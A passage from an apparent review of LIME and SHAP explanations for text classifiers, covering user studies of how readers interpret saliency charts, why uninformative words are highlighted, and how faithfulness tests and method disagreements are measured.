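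Saluja and colleagues suggest that people without explanations had a better experience because they had less to deal with. But they said they understood only 7 of the 200 forecasts. The other two groups were asked a slightly different question, whether the explanation had helped, but that can hardly account for so wide a gap. People can evidently rate a display's user experience highly because it leaves out information, even information they need. Experts who call a chart clear and easy to use may also be responding partly to what it omits.

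The study also gives reason to doubt that LIME's bars are easy for everyone. LIME's explanations helped people with a STEM background more often than others (a correlation of 0.48). The researchers tested 14 correlations, so this one may be a coincidence, but it points the opposite way from the result for beginners in the apartment study.

### How readers misjudge coloured words

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence from text on the difference between bars and colour. The researchers showed 50 people 150 short review sentences each, with the words on red backgrounds of varying strength. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important a particular word was to the model. The researchers had assigned the strengths at random, so if a reader went by colour alone, their ratings would not depend on anything else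 about the word.

Colour had the largest influence, but people also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters. The researchers think this is because longer words have a larger coloured area. People also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, which suggests that they mixed their own view of what mattered in a review with what the colours showed. The same colour had less influence in a longer sentence.

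Word length again had an effect when 25 German speakers judged sentences for a fact-checking task. Word position also mattered, though it had not in English. In a third study, with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores, word length again distorted the ratings.

The third study also tested bars drawn outside the text on a fixed scale. The bars removed the effect of word length, which gives them an advantage over coloured words, but they left most of the other distortions in place. People still judged a word partly by its rank among the other words in the sentence, despite the fixed scale. If readers mainly look for how the words rank, LIME's sorted chart makes that easy to find. This is a guess, because Schuff and colleagues did not compare sorted with unsorted bars.

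Real SHAP scores do not prevent these errors. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used the same task with sentences from Wikipedia. Sixty-four people saw random scores, and 36 saw SHAP scores from a transformer. In both groups, word length and the colours of neighbouring words affected the ratings. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strongly coloured neighbour with no such connection made a word seem less important. The pattern was somewhat different with SHAP scores.

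These findings give reasons both for and against scoring whole phrases, as SHAP does. Readers seem to combine the words of a phrase anyway, so one score for the whole phrase may suit the way they read. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep scoring single words. But a six-word phrase covers a large area in one colour. If area affects phrases as it affects words, a long phrase with a modest score could look more important than a short word with a higher one. Neither study tested this, because both coloured each word separately.

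### Right-to-left languages

The display can also be so hard to read that the method hardly matters. In September 2026, Zia and Malik tested how LIME and SHAP charts display words in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. They drew 200 words in each language as chart labels, had text-recognition software read them, and counted the wrong characters. With the usual settings, the error rate was between 82 and 98 per cent. A common workaround, which rearranges the letters before drawing them, raised the error rate for Urdu to 99.8 per cent.

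In 2026 a new version of Matplotlib, the plotting library that draws both methods' charts, fixed the default labels for Arabic and Persian but reversed the text for anyone who still used the workaround. Zia and Malik wrote a program that draws the labels correctly in all four languages without changing any scores. The program does not change the layout, so the bars still run from left to right.

An Urdu speaker who rated one of the faulty charts would be judging Matplotlib's display rather than the explanation method. However, the study involved no human readers, and its classifiers were simple linear models. It also left out SHAP's default text plot, so it does not show how well that display works in these languages.

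### Testing both methods in both displays

To separate the two causes, researchers would have to show each method's scores in each display, using the same classifier and the same texts.

| | LIME's bar chart | SHAP's coloured text and axis |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's scores | LIME as people usually see it | LIME's scores, coloured and placed on an axis |
| SHAP's scores | SHAP's strongest pieces as ranked bars | SHAP as people usually see it |

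Sutoyo and colleagues compared LIME's scores in LIME's display with SHAP's scores in SHAP's display, so the method and the display changed together. Ledel and Herbold compared something close to both methods' scores in LIME's display. Kaufman and colleagues came close to comparing SHAP's scores in the two displays, but with tabular data. None of these studies put LIME's scores into SHAP's display.

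An experiment that tested both methods with both displays would measure the effect of each factor by averaging over the other. It could also show whether the effect of the display depends on the method. For example, phrases might work best as coloured passages and single words as bars.

Researchers would need to show all four groups the same number of pieces of text, or SHAP's display would also give people more to read. Both methods should also score the same pieces, whether words or phrases. Otherwise a preference for phrases would look like a preference for Shapley values.

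SHAP's axis is also awkward for LIME, whose scores don't have to add up to the classifier's prediction. In the three-word example from the beginning, the axis would run from about 0.05 to 0.85, although the classifier's probability was 0.93. The chart would have to show the missing 0.08 as unexplained, or readers would misjudge the prediction.

Such an experiment would need far more than ten people. Suppose each participant sees one combination, and ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1. The experiment would then need about 350 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between the methods. Each participant's rating would count towards both comparisons, so 350 would also be more than enough to detect a one-point difference between the displays.

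## Why explanations highlight uninformative words

Some high-scoring words look useless in any chart, and changing the chart does not change which words get high scores. In the architecture-debt study, the explanations highlighted "from", "class" and "camel", the kind of words that several experts wanted to filter out. "From" could appear in any bug report, a class is a basic unit of Java code, and Camel is one of the projects that supplied the issues.

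Sutoyo and colleagues call the problem "inherent to current explanation methods", which sometimes give weight to common or project-specific terms, and suggest better feature selection or filtering. But they don't report testing whether the classifier was using these words. If it was, the explanations were correct and the problem is in the classifier or its training data.

### What the classifier could have learned

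The training data may explain why "class" is highlighted. To find issues to label, the researchers searched more than 103,000 issues for keywords, and "class" is among the top keywords from two of their three extraction methods. They labelled samples of matching and non-matching issues by hand. By their published counts, about 47 per cent of the matching issues were clear or borderline debt, compared with 16 per cent of the non-matching ones. If issues containing "class" followed this pattern, the word was useful evidence of debt in the training data.

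"From" is not among the top keywords, but it often appears with "move" and "remove", which are. "Camel" would help the classifier if debt was more common in the labelled Camel issues than in those from other projects.

This evidence is circumstantial, but the theory of LIME also gives a reason not to blame the method too quickly. Mardaoui and Garreau analysed a simple rule that returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review and a wide bandwidth, their approximations give "food" a score of about 0.7, "about" and "everything" 0.2 each, and all other words nearly zero. The scores matched their theory when they ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a review with 35 distinct words. "About" is as uninformative a word as "from", but a good explanation has to include it because the rule depends on it.

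They obtained a similar result for linear models that use TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that appear in many documents. LIME's score for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient for that word and the word's TF-IDF value. Low TF-IDF values therefore reduce the influence of words like "from" in these models. BERT doesn't automatically give common words less weight, so it can more easily learn to use them.

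These results cover simple classifiers and large samples. With a transformer, an uninformative word can also appear in the chart for reasons unrelated to what the classifier learned.

### Testing whether the classifier relies on a word

The atheism classifier, which depended on "Posting", is the clearest case of a classifier that really relied on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues found that its accuracy fell from 94 per cent on newsgroup messages to 57.3 per cent on web pages about atheism and Christianity. They removed many of the words that would not carry over to other texts and trained a second version, which was less accurate on the newsgroups (88.6 per cent) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0 per cent).

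One check is therefore to test the classifier on texts from a different source. To check whether it relies on the word "camel", researchers could train it on the other nine projects and see how well it does on Camel. A large drop in performance would suggest that it had relied on something specific to Camel, though that could include vocabulary other than the name.

A quicker check is to change the highlighted words and look at the output. ELI5's *black box text classifiers*, a tutorial for a library of explanation tools, deletes words such as "kidney", "medication" and "pain" from a message about kidney stones. The classifier then scores medicine at 0.376, behind Christianity at 0.414, so the words clearly mattered as a group. Replacing words instead of deleting them, and doing so in many texts, provides more independent evidence.

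Researchers can also retrain the classifier with a different random seed. If the word's score disappears, its influence was due to chance in one training run. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) measures agreement by correlating each model's explanation with the average explanation from the other, equivalent models. In its first experiment, the explanations agreed almost perfectly when the sentences had their normal word order, so it is reasonable to expect agreement between retrained models.

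### Noise and the ten-word list

Because LIME's sampling is random, even a word that the classifier ignores gets a score slightly above or below zero. If the linear model typically misses the classifier's output by 0.2, a rough calculation puts the score's standard error at just under 0.01 with the default 5,000 copies and nearly 0.02 with 1,000.

Errors of this size matter because LIME's default chart shows ten words. If the classifier's prediction depends on only three, the chart fills the other seven places with the words that have the next-largest scores. Many of these will be function words because texts contain so many of them.

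Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*. They trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on hospital discharge summaries to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. For 20 summaries, they deleted LIME's top ten words one at a time. The first one or two deletions usually caused a sharp fall in the classifier's confidence, but after three or four, further deletions made little difference. LIME's lists evidently contained some words that mattered, but the rest mattered much less.

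Analysts can check for noise by rerunning LIME with new random seeds to see whether the word's score changes. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) suggests that this does not take many runs. Its stability estimates for LIME and SHAP changed little with the number of runs, although on one dataset five runs overstated how distinct the features were.

SHAP needs the same check if it uses random sampling. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) reports that Kernel SHAP's word scores vary significantly with the random seed, and that they vary more as texts get longer. The partition explainer does not sample randomly, so sampling noise cannot explain why its charts highlight an uninformative word.

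However, a word with a stable score can still be a poor reason for a prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes repeated LIME runs on newsgroup messages about electronics and encryption. For one message, every run selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which the paper considers relevant words that make the model seem very credible. But Sternlight was the surname of a frequent poster in the encryption group, and Netcom was an internet provider. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that classifiers trained on this dataset pick up the names of prolific posters, which are no use on other texts. The repeated runs ruled out noise as the reason LIME selected these words, but the classifier's reliance on them is still a weakness.

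### Broken sentences

Without "from", the sentence "remove the parser from the core module" is ungrammatical. A classifier trained on normal text may change its output because the sentence is odd, and LIME then attributes the change to "from". The problem is worse when many words are missing, and the altered copies LIME generates are missing about half their words on average.

Miok and colleagues wrote a note about an imaginary patient with chest pain and had LIME make 500 masked copies. The classifier gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 of a long hospital stay. One copy, which scored 0.778, was ungrammatical and no longer mentioned the patient's high blood pressure, breathlessness or admission to hospital. The researchers see such results as a fundamental flaw in methods that explain a prediction by altering the text.

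The example is weaker than it looks. The broken copy still mentioned a 65-year-old with diabetes, a chronic disease, pain and nitroglycerin, which are sensible reasons to expect a long stay. Without the probability for the intact note, readers cannot tell whether 0.778 is too high. The intact note was also unusual for this classifier, because all 467 summaries in the dataset came from patients with kidney stones. Even when the classifier makes a confident prediction for a broken text, an uninformative word appears on the chart only if removing it changes the prediction.

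A better check is to replace the word with another that fits the sentence. A language model can automate this by suggesting replacements, but it may suggest the original word, as Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble*. They studied a method that replaces a word with BERT's suggestions, weighted by their probability. In a film review containing the phrase "stepping stone", BERT's top suggestion for "stepping" was "stepping" itself, with a probability of 0.98. The text therefore hardly changed, and the word got a score near zero. The score stayed near zero when the researchers randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer, which shows that it had little to do with the classifier.

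Function words are often just as predictable. After "remove the parser", a language model will very probably predict "from", so this method would replace "from" with itself and mark it as unimportant even if the classifier depended on it. The check works only if the replacement must be a different word, and it is hard to find one for "from" that preserves the meaning.

Pham and colleagues also used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's altered texts. This consistently improved LIME's results in tests that removed its top words and retrained the classifier, but it did not consistently improve LIME's agreement with the words people had highlighted.

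### Fluent rewrites in place of deletions

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea and reports much better agreement with people. The method chooses which words of a text to keep, and a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fills the gaps with other words. The language model rewrites each text 20 times, trying to preserve the classifier's label in half of the rewrites and to change it in the other half. A linear model then produces the word scores, as in ordinary LIME.

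The researchers explained the predictions of BERT classifiers on 150 short texts, 50 from each of three datasets, and compared the word scores with the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. The figures below are the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one (the ROC-AUC). Random scores would give 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
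|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (partition explainer) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrases) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues say LIME did poorly on ungrammatical sentences because its broken texts provide no signal. But without signal, LIME should score about 0.5. A score of 0.255 means it ranked marked words below unmarked ones about three times out of four, which requires a systematic cause.

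The LIME scores may have been for the wrong class. By default, LIME's software explains class 1, which is "acceptable" in the dataset of ungrammatical sentences. A word that makes a sentence ungrammatical would then rightly get a negative score. The same default would reverse the scores for about half of the film reviews, giving a result near 0.5, and in the hate-speech data class 1 is usually "normal". With the signs reversed, LIME would score about 0.75 on the ungrammatical sentences and 0.66 on the hateful posts, higher than LIME-LLM. This is a guess based on the pattern of results, but it is reason enough to distrust the reported improvements of 34 to 135 per cent over LIME.

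LIME-LLM's lead over SHAP does not depend on that guess, but it is less clear on a second measure, PR-AUC, which gives more weight to whether the highest-scoring words are among the marked words. For film reviews, SHAP has a PR-AUC of 0.455 and LIME-LLM has 0.425. With only 50 texts per dataset, gaps of this size may not mean much.

Agreement with people is also a test of plausibility. LIME-LLM uses a language model that can recognize words people find hateful or full of praise, and it masks such words so that the label can change. Its explanations could therefore look sensible partly because of the language model's choice of words, even if the classifier relies on different ones. A more revealing test would use a classifier trained to depend on "camel" and check whether LIME-LLM identifies that word.

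The method also needs a call to a large language model for every explanation. Mihaila and colleagues have not tried it on long texts, and a bug report of several hundred words would be harder to rewrite in a controlled way than a single sentence.

### Phrases, repeated words and fragments

Sometimes an uninformative word gets its score from its neighbours. If SHAP's partition explainer never splits "remove from core", it gives "from" as much credit as "remove". Allowing the explainer more calls to the classifier can let it split the phrase and test whether "from" contributed anything.

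LIME can produce the same pattern without grouping words. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that if a classifier responds only when several words are all present, LIME gives each of them the same score. For a long text and a wide bandwidth, their formula gives each word about 0.5 when there are two and 0.3 when there are three. If a transformer responds to "remove from core" as a unit, "from" will look as important as the other two words. Testing "from" in other sentences can show whether this is happening. If it affects the prediction only when it appears beside "remove", its importance comes from the phrase.

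Repetition can also raise a word's score. By default, LIME gives each distinct word one score, so the score for "class" in a long issue may combine one important use with several trivial ones. Scoring each occurrence separately shows where the effect comes from. Some libraries that include LIME do this by default, such as DIANNA (*Source code for lime_text*) and ferret, a library for comparing explanation methods.

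Finally, a highlighted word may be a fragment of something longer. DIANNA's version of LIME splits text at punctuation, so a Java package name such as "org.apache.camel" becomes three words. "Camel" may then be highlighted because it names the component an issue is about. ferret applies LIME to the classifier's own tokens, which can be smaller than words, so a rare word such as "decoupled" may appear as two or three meaningless pieces. Finding the highlighted item in the original text and scoring the whole name or word usually clears this up.

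### Checking three words in one issue

Here is how the checks might work for one Camel issue that the classifier labels as debt with a probability of 0.90. All the numbers are invented, and LIME uses 1,000 copies per run.

| Check | "camel" | "class" | "from" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the first chart | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Average score over ten runs | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Lowest and highest score | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
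| Each occurrence scored separately | 0.12 (occurs once) | 0.05 in "move the class", about 0 elsewhere | About 0 everywhere |
| Probability of debt after a replacement | 0.79 with "kafka" | 0.89 with "interface" | 0.90 with "out of" |

"From" was noise. Its score averages close to zero, and the first chart happened to show its highest value. "Class" has a stable score, but only in the phrase "move the class", and replacing it with "interface" hardly changes the probability. If changing "move the class" to "rename the class" lowers the probability to 0.70, the classifier is responding to the idea of moving code between parts of the system, which is a good reason, and "class" gets part of the score for that idea because it is in the phrase.

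"Camel" is the worrying word. Its score is stable, and replacing it with another project's name lowers the predicted probability of debt by 0.11. To test whether this happens in other issues, the researchers could take 200 Kafka issues that are not debt and change "kafka" to "camel". If false alarms rise from, say, 30 to 48, the classifier is treating the project's name as evidence of debt, and the explanation correctly highlighted it.

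A classifier may still use a word even if replacing it barely changes the output, because a text often contains several clues and the others can be enough for the same prediction. Pham and colleagues found that deleting a single word only marginally affected a classifier's accuracy.

### What a filter hides

Filtering out uninformative words makes charts of explanations look better. Miok and colleagues collected LIME's top ten words for 20 discharge summaries and plotted the most frequent ones. The raw chart included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After they removed common function words, symbols and trivial words, the chart showed medical terms such as "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral".

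The raw chart probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because it counts how often words appeared in the top-ten lists, not how much they influenced the predictions. "And" occurs in nearly every summary and so has 20 chances to reach a list, while "cystoscopy" has a chance only in summaries that mention the procedure.

Some of the discarded items may also have been informative. "No" reverses the meaning of "fever" or "pain". In these hospital records, underscores stand for names, dates and other details removed to protect patients, and a longer stay may well produce more of them. A classifier that counts underscores would be a poor medical tool, but readers of the filtered chart would not see the problem. Miok and colleagues warn that filtering can discard words that make sense only as part of a phrase, and they suggest identifying medical phrases before removing anything.

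Filtering can distort research as well. *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations* (Jeyaraj and Delany, 2025) compared the words chosen by LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the transformer's attention weights with the words that people had marked as signs of a gender stereotype. It repeated the comparison for hate speech and film reviews, using a BERT classifier for each task. The table shows the overlap, which is the number of words that both the method and the people chose, divided by the number that either chose.

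| Task | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes, words marked by at least two of three people | 32.4% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 37.9% |
| Stereotypes, words marked by all three | 23.9% | 11.7% | 26.2% | 17.3% |
| Hate speech | 44% | 65% | 54% | 56% |
| Positive film reviews | 5% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Negative film reviews | 4% | 7% | 8% | 8% |

SHAP agreed with people more than LIME did in every comparison but one. LIME did better on words that all three people marked, possibly because it highlights fewer words. The three people all agreed on few words, mostly obvious ones such as "woman" and "men", and the score on this measure drops with every extra word a method highlights. Combining several methods raised the best agreement on stereotypes only from 37.9 to 38.2 per cent.

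These figures don't measure how often each method highlights useless words, because Jeyaraj and Delany ignored the scores of common function words before making the comparison. They then observed that the methods rarely picked out "he", "she" or "her". Standard lists of function words include these pronouns, so the filter may have removed them. The pronouns are among the most important words to check in a classifier of gender stereotypes, and some of the people had marked "he" and "she" as signs of a stereotype.

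Ribeiro and colleagues removed words from the classifier's training data rather than hiding them in the explanation chart. They showed LIME explanations of the atheism classifier to non-experts in machine learning, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and asked which words the classifier should not use. They then retrained it without those words and repeated the process twice. Each resulting classifier took under 11 minutes of people's time in total and did much better on the new web pages. If a filter had hidden "Posting", "Host" and "Re" from the explanations, nobody could have marked those words for removal.

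That classifier treated each word separately, so deleting a word from its training data was simple. Deleting the word "from" in a transformer's training texts would make many sentences ungrammatical. For "camel", it would be better to replace all project names with the same placeholder and retrain. Even then, the classifier might recognise Camel by the names of its components, just as the newsgroup classifier could use the names of posters after the headers were removed.

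The experts' request to hide these words is still reasonable for people who only need to read the chart. A project manager cannot retrain the classifier and gains nothing from seeing "from" among the reasons. But the chart should still include the hidden words' effect. It could combine them in a single bar labelled "other words", and a large bar would show that much of the prediction depended on them. The people who maintain the classifier need the full list, at least until they have checked the words they want to hide.

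## Which method follows the classifier more closely, and how practitioners choose

A maintainer who finds "camel" near the top of a chart can test that word by hand, but nobody can do this for every word in thousands of explanations. Researchers comparing the faithfulness of whole methods therefore automate the test. They delete the words an explanation ranks highest, or everything except those words, and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

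LIME clearly beat SHAP in tests of this kind on software issues, but SHAP had done better in most of the automated tests on detectors of machine-written text. Practitioners seem to choose between the two largely by reputation, familiarity and intuition, and seldom run such tests.

### Deleting the top words, or keeping only them

The two best-known measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues for language models that give reasons for their answers. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after the selected words are gone. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) writes both as averages over many texts. For a single text they are

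$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus e)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid e)$$

where $x$ is the text, $\hat{y}$ is the class that the classifier predicts for it, $e$ is the set of selected words and $x \setminus e$ is the text without them. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means the classifier needed those words. For sufficiency a low value is good, because it means the words support nearly the same prediction on their own.

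In the three-word example from the beginning, the classifier gives "remove cyclic dependency" a 0.93 probability of being debt. The measures for this example are as follows.

| Selected words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dependency | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| cyclic | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| cyclic, dependency | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
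| remove, dependency | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The same mistake can affect one measure much more than the other. "Cyclic" and "dependency" are the best pair on both. An explanation that picked "remove" instead of "cyclic" would lose little comprehensiveness, because deleting "dependency" is enough to break up the phrase. Its sufficiency would be much worse, at 0.43 instead of 0.08, because "dependency" without "cyclic" does not support the prediction.

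Both measures depend only on which words an explanation ranks highest. LIME and SHAP rank the three words in the same order, so they would get identical results here even though their scores differ. These tests cannot show whether a score is the right size, so SHAP's results do not improve just because its scores add up to the prediction.

Researchers must choose how many words to select, so *ERASER* also averages the results over several cut-offs. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which applies both measures to LIME and Kernel SHAP, uses the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of tokens and also averages over three random seeds.

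Other researchers use the same names for different tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines comprehensiveness as how often deleting the top words changes the predicted class, and sufficiency as how often the top words alone preserve it, so high sufficiency is good. Keeping only "cyclic dependency" would give a sufficiency of 1 under this definition and 0.08 under the original one, and both are good scores.

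Both measures also rely on the classifier's output for texts with words removed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects these texts and changes the classifier's output for them, but not for normal texts. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, and that of LIME's words from 0.16 to 0.66. This manipulation would not happen by accident, but it shows that a high score does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

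### LIME's lead on software issues

Heo and Lee (2026), in *Explainable AI for Issue Classification*, extended Ledel and Herbold's bug study from two classes to three: bugs, enhancements and questions. They used a version of seBERT that other researchers had trained for this task, and explained its predictions for 300 GitHub issues, 100 from each class. They inspected six issues by hand and measured faithfulness on the 230 that the classifier labelled correctly.

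| Number of top words | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, SHAP | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.162 | 0.040 | 0.281 | 0.377 |
| 10 | 0.227 | 0.077 | 0.227 | 0.306 |
| 20 | 0.289 | 0.130 | 0.157 | 0.219 |

LIME did better at every cut-off. Deleting SHAP's top 20 words lowered the probability less than deleting LIME's top five. LIME also did better when the researchers measured the changes on a logarithmic scale, but this adds little evidence because the deletions were the same.

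Heo and Lee report no significance test, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.15 in comprehensiveness at ten words. Even if the difference between the methods had a standard deviation of 0.5 across issues, the gap would be more than four times its standard error.

The lack of a random baseline is a bigger problem. On the detectors of machine-written text, deleting ten random words had as much effect as deleting the top ten from either method. Without the same comparison for the 230 issues, it is hard to tell whether LIME's 0.227 is good or whether SHAP's 0.077 is better than picking words at random.

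Heo and Lee also counted which pieces of text each method highlighted most often. These are the top three for each class:

| Class | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | "bug", "not", "reproduce" | "not", "images.", "Describe the" |
| Enhancement | "add", "would", "like" | "github.", "Add", "md" |
| Question | "question", "trying", "vips" | "new", "trying to", "many" |

They found LIME's words easier to interpret, which is a judgement about plausibility. Some of SHAP's odd entries make more sense in context. Many GitHub projects have a bug report template with headings like "Describe the bug", which is probably where "Describe the" comes from. The list for bugs also includes "user-" and "githubusercontent.", which are parts of the web address GitHub gives to uploaded screenshots. A classifier could reasonably learn that issues with screenshots and template headings tend to be bugs, even though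 no developer would give that as the reason.

The counts favour LIME because SHAP can highlight the same word as part of many different phrases, and each phrase counts as a separate entry. A word that SHAP often highlights may therefore never reach the top of its list. For enhancements, SHAP's top entry, "Github.", appeared only about four times, while LIME's "add" appeared about 25 times.

### Why the ranking changes between studies

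SHAP's lead on the detectors came mainly from the pointing game and the stability tests. The two methods were close in the deletion test, the only one resembling Heo and Lee's. Schoenegger and colleagues report that accuracy fell slightly faster with LIME when they removed fewer than ten words, but fell further with SHAP when they removed ten. They could not say which pattern is preferable. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

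Each test also depends on an assumption about what counts as important. In the pointing game, the assumption is that a detector labels a mixed text "machine" because of its machine-written sentences. In a deletion test, a method scores best if it ranks first the words whose removal most damages the prediction. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that this may not suit Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of other words.

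LIME's calculation is closer to the deletion test, because it gives most weight to texts that have lost few words. This could explain its lead in comprehensiveness, but not the lead in sufficiency, which depends on nearly empty texts that LIME gives almost no weight.

Deletion may also be a poor test for these detectors, because missing words can themselves look like a sign of human writing. Schoenegger and colleagues deleted the top ten words from texts that the detectors had got wrong, which should have removed the cause of the mistake. This corrected 57 per cent of the mistakes with LIME and 62 per cent with SHAP, but deleting random words corrected 75 per cent.

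The studies probably also used different versions of the methods. Heo and Lee do not report how many altered copies LIME made, so it may have made the default 5,000, compared with at most 1,000 in the detector study. They do not name their SHAP variant either, but multi-word entries such as "Describe the" suggest that they used the partition explainer.

If so, the way the partition explainer shares scores within phrases could have lowered SHAP's results a lot. Suppose that "does not work" raises the probability of "bug" by 0.45, almost entirely because of "not". If the explainer never splits the phrase, each of the three words gets 0.15, and another word, "crash", ranks first with 0.20. Deleting SHAP's top word then lowers the probability by about 0.20. LIME scores the words separately and can rank "not" first, in which case deleting its top word lowers the probability by about 0.45. The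 phrase may well be the better explanation for a reader, but SHAP does worse on the test because it doesn't identify the one word that matters.

Heo and Lee may also have removed more text for LIME than for SHAP, because LIME by default scores all occurrences of a word together. If they removed every "bug" for LIME but one token at a time for SHAP, removing ten words would have deleted more text for LIME. It is unclear from their description whether they did this.

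Phrases cannot explain every reversal. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared LIME with Shapley value sampling, which estimates a score for each word separately. They tested both on three tasks and three types of classifier. For each combination, they averaged five measures:

- how well the scores matched words that people had marked
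- how well the scores indicated the classifier's confidence
- how much performance fell as they masked the top words
- whether classifiers that processed a text similarly got similar explanations
- whether texts that a classifier processed similarly got similar explanations

These are the averages for the transformer, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | LIME | Shapley sampling | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
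| Does one sentence contradict or follow from another? | 0.809 | 0.479 | 0.201 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.604 | 0.481 | 0.517 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.553 | 0.667 | 0.185 |

LIME had the higher average in six of the nine combinations of task and classifier, but which method led depended on both. On film reviews, LIME led with the transformer, but Shapley sampling led with the two older types of network. With one of these, an LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time, Shapley sampling averaged 0.605 and LIME averaged 0.233.

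These averages include agreement with people, so they don't measure faithfulness alone. For the transformer on film reviews, random scores even had a higher average than Shapley sampling. Atanasova and colleagues recommended neither method. They found that gradient-based methods, which need access to the network's internals, did best overall and were more faithful than both.

More recent work shows a similar pattern. *DeepFaith* (2025) ranks explanation methods by their average position over ten faithfulness tests. For an LSTM that classified film reviews, Kernel SHAP's average rank was 5.0 and LIME's was 7.7 (lower is better). With a transformer, LIME's average rank was 6.8 on film reviews but 4.5 on news articles. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) warns that even two deletion-based measures can disagree, since the explanations that need the fewest deletions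 to change the classifier's answer may have the worst sufficiency.

The evidence does not show that either method is generally more faithful on text. LIME, at least in the form that Heo and Lee tested, has a strong result for finding single words that change seBERT's classification of an issue. SHAP has better results for locating the relevant part of a text and for giving stable scores. To find out which method suits its own classifier, a team will have to test both on it.

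### When LIME and SHAP disagree

One issue that Heo and Lee inspected was a bug report that the classifier had labelled as a question, with a probability of 0.57. LIME indicated that the word "error" did not support "question", while SHAP indicated that it did. Heo and Lee considered LIME's explanation more helpful, because a developer would recognise "error" as a sign of a bug. But the classifier got the issue wrong, so SHAP could still have been right about how it used the word. Replacing "error" and checking how the probability of "question" changed would have shown which explanation was more accurate.

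Explanation methods often disagree in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at three companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods to understand the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed.

To judge whether explanations disagreed, the data scientists looked at whether they had the same top features (21 people), gave them the same direction (19), put them in the same order (18) and agreed on the relative importance of particular features that interested them (16). They rarely counted different scores as disagreement, and all but one said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable.

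Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Suppose LIME's top three words for an issue are "not", "bug" and "error", and SHAP's are "not", "error" and "steps". Two of the three words are in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.67. Only "not" has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0.33. If "error" counts for the class in one explanation and against it in the other, sign agreement is also 0.33.

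The researchers compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on news texts classified by an LSTM. They looked at the top 11 words of each explanation, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1. This measure is very strict, because two lists with the same 11 words score zero if one list moves its last word to the top. The figure is still low for people who care about the order, and the methods also disagreed on the less strict measures.

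LIME agreed with the other methods more than Kernel SHAP did, with an average rank correlation of 0.273 against 0.113. This does not make LIME more faithful, because methods can agree because they share a fault. The results also do not show how much LIME and SHAP would disagree about a transformer, particularly if SHAP scored phrases.

On images, by contrast, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Both methods scored the same ready-made regions of each picture, such as the outline of an object, instead of single pixels. They might agree more on text too if both scored the same phrases, though the researchers did not test this.

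### How practitioners pick a side

Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people what they would do about a disagreement. Thirteen were academics and 12 worked in industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. The data were tabular. A neural network used seven facts about a defendant, such as age and number of earlier offences, to predict a commercial risk score for reoffending. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations, which the researchers had chosen because the two explanations in each pair disagreed strongly.

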